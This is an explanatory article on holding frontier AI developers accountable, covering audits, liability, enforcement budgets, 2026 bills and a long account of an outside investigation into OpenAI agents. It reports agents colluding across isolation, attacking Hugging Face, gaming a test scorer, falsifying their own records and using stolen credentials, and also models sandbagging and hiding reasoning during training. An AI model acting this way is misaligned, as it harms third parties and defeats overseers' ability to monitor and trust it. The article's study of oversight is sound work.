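# What it takes to hold AI developers accountable, and what it costs: verification, liability and enforcement budgets

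## What accountability consists of

AI accountability is the practice of making the companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence answer for the risks and harms of their systems. It covers hiring software and medical devices as well as chatbots, but the hardest cases involve frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier developer knows far more about its models than its customers, its regulators or any court do, because it runs the tests, keeps the logs and decides what to publish. Holding it accountable therefore requires a way to check its claims, a rule about who pays when a model causes harm, and an authority with the budget to act.

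### From information to consequences

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain. The chain starts with information, in the form of documents, disclosures and access to the system. People use this information to evaluate the system, and the evaluation helps somebody decide who is responsible for a problem. Consequences then follow through a court, a regulator or the market. The report presents the view of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. It draws on more than 1,400 comments the agency received after asking the public in April 2023 how to hold AI companies to account. About 175 of the comments came from organizations, nearly half of them in industry.

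Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help users break into computer networks. An outside tester gets access to the model and the developer's own test records, tries several hundred requests, and finds that the model helps with a tenth of them. Someone then has to decide who is responsible. The developer made the claim, but another company may have built the product that intruders used and switched off a filter. A regulator can fine somebody, or a victim can collect damages, only after responsibility is settled.

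Accountability requires both information and a means of acting on it. Goodman points out that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, because its effect depends on liability rules, regulation and whether customers can use what they learn. A right to sue is also of little use without information. A person whom an AI system wrongly screened out of a job may not know that software made the decision, let alone be able to prove it.

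The NTIA's work covers the early links in the accountability chain much more fully than the late ones. Its chapter on consequences, *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), names liability, regulatory enforcement and markets as the structures that matter, but leaves the design of liability to courts, agencies and legislatures. The report dates from the Biden administration and no longer describes federal policy, but the chain is still useful for finding the weak point in an accountability scheme.

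### Testing, checking and auditing

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is one kind, in which testers act as attackers and look for flaws. Developers evaluate their own models.

Verification means checking whether a developer's claims are true, and it doesn't always involve testing the model. For example, if a company claims that its safety team had the power to stop a launch, the evidence is in emails, meeting records and staff members' memories.

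An audit is a structured outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using information the public does not have. Goodman reserves the word for independent work, so a company that inspects itself is doing a self-assessment. An auditor can check only the developer's own claims, or can also measure the system against criteria that somebody else chose. A company that promises little will pass an audit that checks only its claims. Goodman recommended that auditors apply outside criteria whatever the company has claimed.

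The confidence an audit's result deserves depends on what the auditor could see or use. This access can range from the public chatbot alone to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), logs, staff and internal documents. Some proposals grade audits by assurance level according to the auditor's access.

Some of the NTIA's commenters warned that auditors can become captive to the clients who pay them. Strict independence rules would help, but they would also shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors. In NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group answered that audits cost little compared with developing the system. Both were talking in 2023 about AI systems in general, and a deep audit of a frontier developer could cost much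 more.

### Who pays for harm

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, wipes a hospital's records. Under a negligence rule, the hospital wins only if it shows that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Under strict liability, the hospital has to show that the agent caused the loss, and the developer pays even if it tested thoroughly. The state can also impose a regulatory penalty on a developer for breaking a rule, such as a duty to test before release, even if no agent has caused any harm.

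These rules require different evidence. A negligence case needs evidence from inside the company about what it tested and what its engineers knew, as well as evidence of what a careful rival would have done. Under strict liability, the victim can skip most of that inquiry, but tracing a loss to one particular model can still be hard. A penalty requires a regulator to notice the breach. All of these rules are less effective against a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award.

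Legislators sometimes add a safe harbor, a rule that shields a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions, which might include passing an audit. Goodman found that few commenters addressed the idea. Some doubted that AI companies should get this protection, and a number wanted it for researchers who test systems in good faith. The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned the NTIA about "liability-washing", in which companies buy audits to escape liability. This is a serious worry for any scheme that grants legal protection in return for audits, since a weak audit would both miss the fault and block the lawsuit.

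### Who pays for enforcement

Enforcement capacity means the staff, skills, money, computing power and legal powers an authority needs to detect and punish breaches. Money does not buy all of these. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, whom Goodman quotes, observed that many US agencies lack both the authority to make companies keep their data and models, or to subpoena them, and the technical ability to audit them. But taxpayers, the industry or offenders have to pay for examiners, lawyers and computers.

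Tax funding keeps the authority financially independent of the companies it supervises. But a legislature can cut the budget in any year, and the general public pays to inspect a few very rich firms.

A supervisory fee makes regulated companies pay for their own supervision, so the cost falls on those who create the risk. The legislature can also set the fee to rise as the industry grows. But officials whose salaries come from a handful of companies may hesitate to do anything that would shrink those companies or drive them abroad.

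Penalties are a poor main source of funding for an enforcement authority, even though they make offenders pay. The money arrives irregularly, and only after the authority has paid for the investigation. Officials also have a reason to pursue easy fines before important breaches. The worst problem is that an authority would collect nothing if it deterred every breach.

Goodman urged Congress to support and fund the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's new body for testing AI. A footnote in the report mentioned fees as another possible funding model, without taking a position.

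### When a breach pays

The logic of deterrence fits in one line. Call the money a company saves by breaking a rule *S*, the penalty *F*, and the chance that an authority both detects the breach and punishes it *p*. The breach pays unless

*p* × *F* > *S*.

A hypothetical developer could save $50 million by skipping a required round of safety tests and releasing its model early. Even a $500 million penalty, ten times the saving, would deter it only if the chance of detection and punishment exceeded 10%.

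| Chance of detection and punishment | Expected penalty | Average result of the breach | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | $40 million gain | more than $2.5 billion |
| 5% | $25 million | $25 million gain | more than $1 billion |
| 10% | $50 million | break-even | more than $500 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $50 million loss | more than $250 million |

The last column shows why legislators like large fines. Raising a fine in a statute costs nothing, while raising the chance of detection means hiring people. This approach has limits, because a company cannot pay more than it has and judges may be reluctant to impose ruinous fines for a missed test.

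Splitting *p* into its parts shows how verification, liability and budgets depend on one another. Suppose outside examiners would discover the skipped tests 40% of the time, and the authority has enough lawyers to carry one in five discovered cases through to a penalty. Then *p* is 8%, the expected penalty is $40 million, and the developer still comes out ahead by skipping the tests. Doubling either the discovery rate or the share of cases carried through raises *p* to 16% and the expected penalty to $80 million, which is enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable. But improving one rate doesn't help if the other is zero, as when nobody can act on the audits or the legal department never learns of a breach. The liability rule affects both *F*, because it sets the size of the penalty, and *p*, because it determines how much an authority or a victim has to prove.

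Accuracy matters as much as vigilance. Suppose the authority punishes 16% of developers who skip the tests but, because of bad evaluations, also punishes 8% of those who run them. A developer who runs the tests now expects to lose $40 million to penalties, and one who skips them expects to lose $80 million. Running the tests therefore reduces expected penalties by only $40 million but costs $50 million, so skipping them is again cheaper.

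This crude model assumes that a company weighs only money, knows its odds and has no particular fear of a very large loss. Real executives also worry about their reputations. But a company may gain far more than the cost of the tests by releasing early if that puts it ahead of rivals, and nobody outside the company can estimate that gain well. The main argument for letting an authority block a release beforehand is that a fine comes too late for irreversible harm, and blocking also stops the developer from gaining by releasing early.

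A government's power to test AI models before release depends on its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework with a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop, and calls it the hardest part to define.

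### Four views in 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it and had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Much of the disagreement between them is about who would do the examining.

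Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy want public examiners with legal powers. Their discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also looks to a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Public examiners can demand information that contractors would have to request, and they don't depend on the company for future business. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry that has to start from scratch. But public examination would work only if the government could staff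 it and act quickly, and most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that a government certifies as competent to assess AI risks. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for a law requiring independent monitors inside the companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin included independent audits in the original FRONTIER Act, which they proposed in July. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's new version. Private firms can probably hire specialists faster than a government can, which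 leaves the government the smaller job of supervising them. However, auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them.

Putting liability first means relying mainly on the prospect of damages to make developers prevent harm. Supporters argue that a developer knows its own risks best and, if it has to pay for the harm, will find the cheapest way to prevent it, without a regulator writing rules that go out of date within months. In comments to the NTIA in 2023, Senator Dick Durbin said that resisting exemptions from liability was perhaps the most important task. In 2026, calls for liability tend to come with calls for other measures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, calling for "robust legal liability" together with regulation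 and an end to the race between developers. The SAFE draft combines examiners with liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. Lawsuits alone would leave the victim to find the evidence, and would usually begin after the damage.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary self-assessment backed by existing law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. In September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on safety commitments that have no enforcement mechanism but that Trump called "morally binding". Supporters of this approach can argue that it starts at once and that audit standards are too immature to write into law. Trade groups such as the Business Roundtable made similar arguments for self-assessment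 in 2023. Not all six signatories believe in self-regulation, however. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation".

The pledges carry no penalty, so deterrence has to come from reputation, customers and whatever existing laws apply. The Federal Trade Commission has brought deception cases against companies that violated their own public statements about privacy and data security, and a broken safety pledge might invite a similar case. But Duball noted that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The accord has since gained some deadlines, though none for finishing the audits. Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January, according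 to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

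## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Between late July and mid-August 2026, some weeks before the White House accord, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to examine a serious failure. The researchers had no legal powers, and OpenAI decided what they could see and could remove non-public information from what they wrote. They still established a good deal that nobody outside the company had known, so the case is useful evidence of what verification by invitation can do.

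### What happened in July

OpenAI used a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass their test, but perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, and most of the attackers seem to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

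Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask about its own data, and did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20. It admitted this publicly a day later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew much of this timeline from OpenAI's own 37-page report, published on August 26 alongside 91 pages from the outside investigators.

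### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the conditions of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on the staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and joined the investigation as a METR contractor.

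The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. METR took no fee but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, which comes to roughly $22,000 per investigator per day on site.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later, so in practice they studied one week. The investigation did not cover agents' use of unauthorized message boards, which had begun in May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

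The agreement also listed seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehavior. None of the questions is about how OpenAI behaved, and the two sides agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

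The investigators had no mandate to ask whether a careful company would have stopped the evaluations. This was a large omission, because a negligence case would depend on the answer. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar (2026) noted that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5, and that the evaluations had continued both times.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it sent comments or redactions four times. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some numbers to protect trade secrets. In return, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work. They could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not flag in the text, and they wrote that it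 had not. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but they are a more credible source than OpenAI would be.

### Finding out what was missing

Outsiders who depend on a company for evidence need a way to tell how much of it the company has handed over. The investigators found one, which is probably the most reusable part of their work.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and part of the log of the agents' main message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full log, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Each message in the log should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so the investigators could check one against the other. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face,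 and the investigators could find the author of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators had proposed a broader set of data as an option on August 3, but OpenAI had preferred to continue without it because collecting the records would take too long. OpenAI changed its mind after the tracing test, and on the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that their roughly 1,300 transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the main board during the week of the attack.

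The additional data showed that agents had falsified entries in their own records. The investigators learned this only on their third visit, so a report written after the two planned days would have missed it. They found clear signs of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case they saw was a small experiment.

An obvious weakness of the test is that OpenAI supplied both sets of records. A company intent on deceiving its visitors could have doctored them to match, but doing that consistently across tens of thousands of messages would be much harder than leaving out some awkward transcripts. Omission is also the more likely problem, whether or not it is deliberate.

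The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements for a full investigation, some of which OpenAI met.

| What METR says a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board for one week |
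| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since the origin of the behavior in training was out of scope |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without the model, the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not test whether the agents would do it again under different circumstances.

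### AI reading AI

According to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), the transcripts alone held about as much text as 10,000 novels. Three people could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the $400,000 paid for that. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model.

The model was a poor analyst in several ways. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, and the model's account did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, it suggested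 that the first might have been too harsh because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but Wijk and colleagues say they might have missed one. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) observed that the same company provided the tool for the inquiry, funded it and was its subject. It also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

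Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and the name stuck. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tried to measure the problem using a different incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an obscure German wiki to exchange messages. Human researchers had already published a report on that incident. Twelve AI models each wrote a report from the raw logs, and their scores combined the quality of the summary with coverage of 38 findings taken from the human report. The best model averaged 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 48.6% when it had two hours, up from 29% with ten minutes.

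OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. The evidence suggests that they weren't protecting OpenAI. They were still reluctant when the designers altered the logs to make the agents appear to be Anthropic's, and the designers found no statistically significant loyalty to one company. An investigator would still want to know about this blind spot before choosing a tool.

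Buying a rival's model may not solve the problem either. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused every request in the test, presumably because the logs were full of hacking. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem at first. They needed OpenAI's cooperation even to read the evidence it had given them, because they could do their work only after it provided a version of its model without the usual cybersecurity filters.

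All this weakens some of the findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a log, and the investigators checked their reconstructed timeline against known times and found a typical error of about 12 seconds. The agents' motives are less certain. The investigators used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. It labeled 97 of them as showing an interest in the scorer, but nobody had time to inspect the labels carefully. The quotations from the agents' reasoning still support the general picture.

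### The price of an invitation

METR declines fees from the companies it assesses to stay financially independent of them, but it still depends on their goodwill. The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this consideration "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

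The investigators deserve credit for saying so, but a reader can't tell which judgment calls they mean. The influence probably affected the numbers less than it affected what they stressed, how bluntly they wrote and how long they argued over redactions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI threatened anybody. It didn't have to, since everyone involved understood that it could choose not to invite the investigators back.

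Their fear was reasonable. Within two weeks of publication, two members of Congress had written to OpenAI and used the investigators' findings against it. Casar cited the 1,200 agents and the falsified records. He also dismissed the investigation, writing that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the data they took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency.

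Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of limiting an independent audit. His best evidence was the German wiki, where outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether the company had given METR and Redwood any data about the wiki, and argued for mandatory audits under his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

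Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who admired the work. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, one commenter called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another said that no other industry would describe a report as independent if its subject could redact it and cut off the investigators' future access. A third thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not examine how the agents' plans began.

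If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's report and whatever Hugging Face could see from its side. It was Wijk and colleagues who explained that the agents already had the answers to the test and were mainly after the scorer, whereas press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators also showed how the agents had divided up the work. One LessWrong commenter called their report limited but much better than a company's account alone, and that seems right. OpenAI also deserves some credit for bringing its critics' most useful source back on site twice, when it could have ended the visit after two days.

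The complaint about scope is harder to answer. OpenAI chose to limit the investigation to one week in July. Other researchers found a second large body of agent messages on a public website without OpenAI's help, so there was plainly more to investigate. The investigators call their access "an excellent precedent". It may be one for companies that want to follow it, but a developer with something worse to hide can choose not to invite investigators.

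The report itself led to no penalty, and any consequences will come from elsewhere. California has sued OpenAI over the incident, and the European Commission has reportedly asked the company how it contains its models.

### A safety board for AI

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want to replace the invitation with a legal duty. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident and bring in outside experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency* (2026). They point out that no government agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to establish what happened and how OpenAI behaved. To reassure developers, the proposal would allow an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria and would limit it to that incident. It would also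 protect some confidential information by law and give one agency priority so that a company did not face several inquiries at once.

Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines. The Board can issue subpoenas, aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and an airline cannot choose which week the Board examines.

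The Board doesn't employ specialists in every aircraft, so it borrows them through what it calls the party system. After a crash, it names organizations as parties to the investigation, typically the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Their engineers and pilots help gather facts under the Board's direction. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The Board's own staff write the analysis, and its five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause. Every party would like the blame to fall on somebody else. This is a weakness of the system but also a safeguard, because parties with opposing interests, such as a manufacturer hoping to find pilot error and the pilots' union, have to work together.

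All this costs fairly little. The NTSB requested $145 million to operate with the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, plus $42 million for a one-time headquarters move, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It had 416 employees in September 2025, after departures and a federal hiring freeze. The agency takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones.

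The budget works out to about $112,000 per domestic case. This average is very rough, because the money also pays for research, appeals and foreign work, and a small-plane accident takes far less effort to investigate than an airliner crash. Even so, the computing for one AI investigation cost more than three times as much, not counting salaries. Investigating an AI incident may be expensive, but the yearly total could still be affordable, since 50 inquiries on that scale would use $20 million of computing.

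### What would have to change

Plane crashes are usually noticed at once, but OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, and might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion. An AI investigation board could therefore open few cases unless developers had to report incidents, including some that hurt nobody. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* described the dispute over such a requirement. The policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that broad disclosure rules can produce little useful information and invite lawsuits, and preferred to focus on critical incidents. The Future Society answered that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation, because companies in court must show that they acted reasonably. Thierer's narrower approach would work well enough for an investigative board if the criteria covered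 near misses as serious as this one.

Preserving evidence would also differ from preserving wreckage, which stays roughly where it fell. Routine resets of OpenAI's test machines erased part of the agents' records, and some agents were trying to alter what remained. A useful law would require developers to keep logs that agents cannot access, and it would also have to cover the model itself. Locking away the research model was a sensible precaution, but a board would need the power to have it run again under secure conditions.

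The party system would be harder to copy. In aviation the manufacturer, the operator and the regulator are separate organizations, whereas OpenAI had built the agents, set their tasks, run the computers and kept the records. An AI board could still find parties with different interests. Hugging Face had its own evidence and strong reasons to press for answers, and ExploitGym's creators could have helped to work out which tasks were impossible. JFrog, whose software the agents had misused, published its own technical report. Rival developers would have the deepest expertise, but OpenAI would understandably object to showing them its research.

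Simply giving the job to the existing Board would not work at present. The NTSB's *M-25-21 Compliance Plan* lists a shortage of specialized AI talent and the need for computing infrastructure among the obstacles to using AI in the agency's own work. A new board would have to compete with AI companies for staff. It would also need models from more than one developer, so that it did not have to analyze the evidence with a model from the developer under investigation. Those models would have to come without the filters that block hacking material.

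Congress would have to decide how much victims could use the findings in lawsuits. Federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the facts its investigators gather can be introduced in other ways. The rule encourages companies to be candid. The same rule would hurt victims more in AI cases, because someone harmed by a model usually has no other way to learn what happened inside the developer. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the board's conclusions out of court but release its factual record.

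The NTSB is a powerful investigator, but it can only recommend changes. It has no authority to regulate or start enforcement actions, and it has issued more than 15,000 safety recommendations that others were free to ignore. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, it produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In February 2026 it complained to lawmakers that a House bill would leave many of those recommendations unfulfilled, including one for collision-warning equipment. That July, its chairwoman was still issuing statements about open NTSB recommendations. But aviation has a regulator, the FAA, that can turn a recommendation into a rule and ground an airline that breaks it. An American AI board would address its recommendations mostly to developers, or to a Congress that has yet to pass a frontier AI law.

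## A proposal for auditing frontier developers at four levels

METR's investigators went to OpenAI because something had already gone wrong. Seven months earlier, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed that outsiders routinely examine every frontier developer and grade each audit by how much confidence its findings deserve.

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, mostly on policy research, and left in October 2024. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that promotes such audits. His 47 co-authors include staff of METR, several universities, an AI insurance company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions. They did not have to agree with every claim in the paper, which probably made it easier to recruit so many of them.

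The plan covers companies that keep their model weights private and whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best in the world. Auditors would look for deliberate misuse, behavior that nobody intended, theft or sabotage of the company's systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every case that involved frontier AI and did serious harm. They left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

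### Beyond the released product

Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false picture of the developer. A large developer runs many models, and the public chatbot may be the best behaved of them. In the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents, so even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

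Results also go out of date. A developer can give the same model a new tool or loosen a filter the day after the auditors leave. Parts that are each safe can be harmful in combination, as when a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. A company may also guard its public interface well but its training servers badly, which can let a thief copy the weights and run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested.

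For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. A company that cannot account for a large share of its chips may be training or running a model unknown to the auditors. To study decision-making, auditors would find out who can approve a release, whether anyone can overrule the safety team, and what staff do after an incident. Interviews might reveal a culture of cutting corners long before test results did.

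### The four levels

The grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), describe how deeply the auditors looked, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies some documents, an organization chart and signed statements about how it trained the model. Auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and interview a few key staff. They can find abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious flaws in the safeguards, but they take the company's word for most other things. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call this an audit.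 They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples of AAL-1.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Auditors look at one or more systems and at the company's general practices. They get samples of logs, records of the company's computing use, some training data, information on past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These checks can expose sloppiness, cherry-picked results and written policies that nobody follows. They can still miss problems in whatever the auditors did not sample, and they depend on the company not trying to fool the auditors.

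At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, auditors stay for years and can examine anything, including the weights, the training data and internal messages about safety. They review big decisions as the developer makes them, and automatic monitoring alerts them when a system changes. Any certificate lapses if the change is important enough. Someone other than the developer has to pay for the audits. Auditors should catch most concealment, including a large secret training run, unless the developer has corrupted the monitoring.

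At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that the developer will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams work from logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and from hardware that proves cryptographically what software it is running. They make surprise inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and have in mind an agreement between the United States and China, whose governments would be unlikely to trust each other's claims.

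| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When Brundage and colleagues thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

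The costs are rough guesses, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 rest on the assumption that heavy investment would start soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. A leader might be any company that in the past year has built a system within three months of the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues ask only for research and pilot projects on AAL-3 and AAL-4.

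AAL-2 looks like the point at which an audit becomes really useful, because an AAL-1 auditor has to trust the company about most of what outsiders cannot see. METR's investigators had some of the access that AAL-2 requires, including internal records and conversations with researchers, but only for one incident and for days instead of months. The grades would also help people interpret the audits that six companies have promised the White House, because the term "external auditor" covers both someone who runs a three-week test and someone who carries out a three-year inspection.

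### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

Most outside testers have only what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can send requests and read the answers. This can be enough to prove that a model does something dangerous, but proving that it doesn't is much harder, because the model may be capable of worse behavior than any they find. Companies also make testing harder by limiting how many requests a tester can send and sometimes changing the model partway through the test.

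Testers can learn much more from a version of the model without safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to discuss a pathogen, they can't tell whether it would give useful information to a user who gets around the refusal. Gray-box access adds part of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind each word. A tester might then find reasoning about whether the model is being tested. With white-box access, auditors have the weights and everything else inside the model. They can retrain it to bring out hidden abilities or study its internal activity directly.

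Auditors can't learn how the company behaves from any of this. They also need logs, which record what the systems did in real use, and documents, which show whether managers followed their own release rules. They can check the documents by interviewing staff. An engineer may explain that a safety review took ten minutes, or that the team wrote the memo after making the decision. Brundage and colleagues also list casual conversations and sitting in on meetings as sources.

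Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine training as well. A model might start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before the company produces the final version, the one everybody tests. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo asks for access to intermediate versions of the model and to the training data and records, and for an account of how staff responded to warning signs. This account matters because a developer that sees alarming reasoning may repeatedly train the model on more acceptable reasoning. Although each correction is sensible, together they could teach the model to hide its bad reasoning.

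Apollo has tried the simplest part of this on a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Apollo did some extra training, then tested different versions in a scenario about breaking a promise. An earlier version chose what the automatic grader would reward over what the developer wanted 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. An auditor who saw only the late version would know there was a problem but not that training had been making it worse.

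### Checking one claim

METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Suppose a developer announces that "our monitoring catches most unsafe agent actions". The numbers in the example below are invented.

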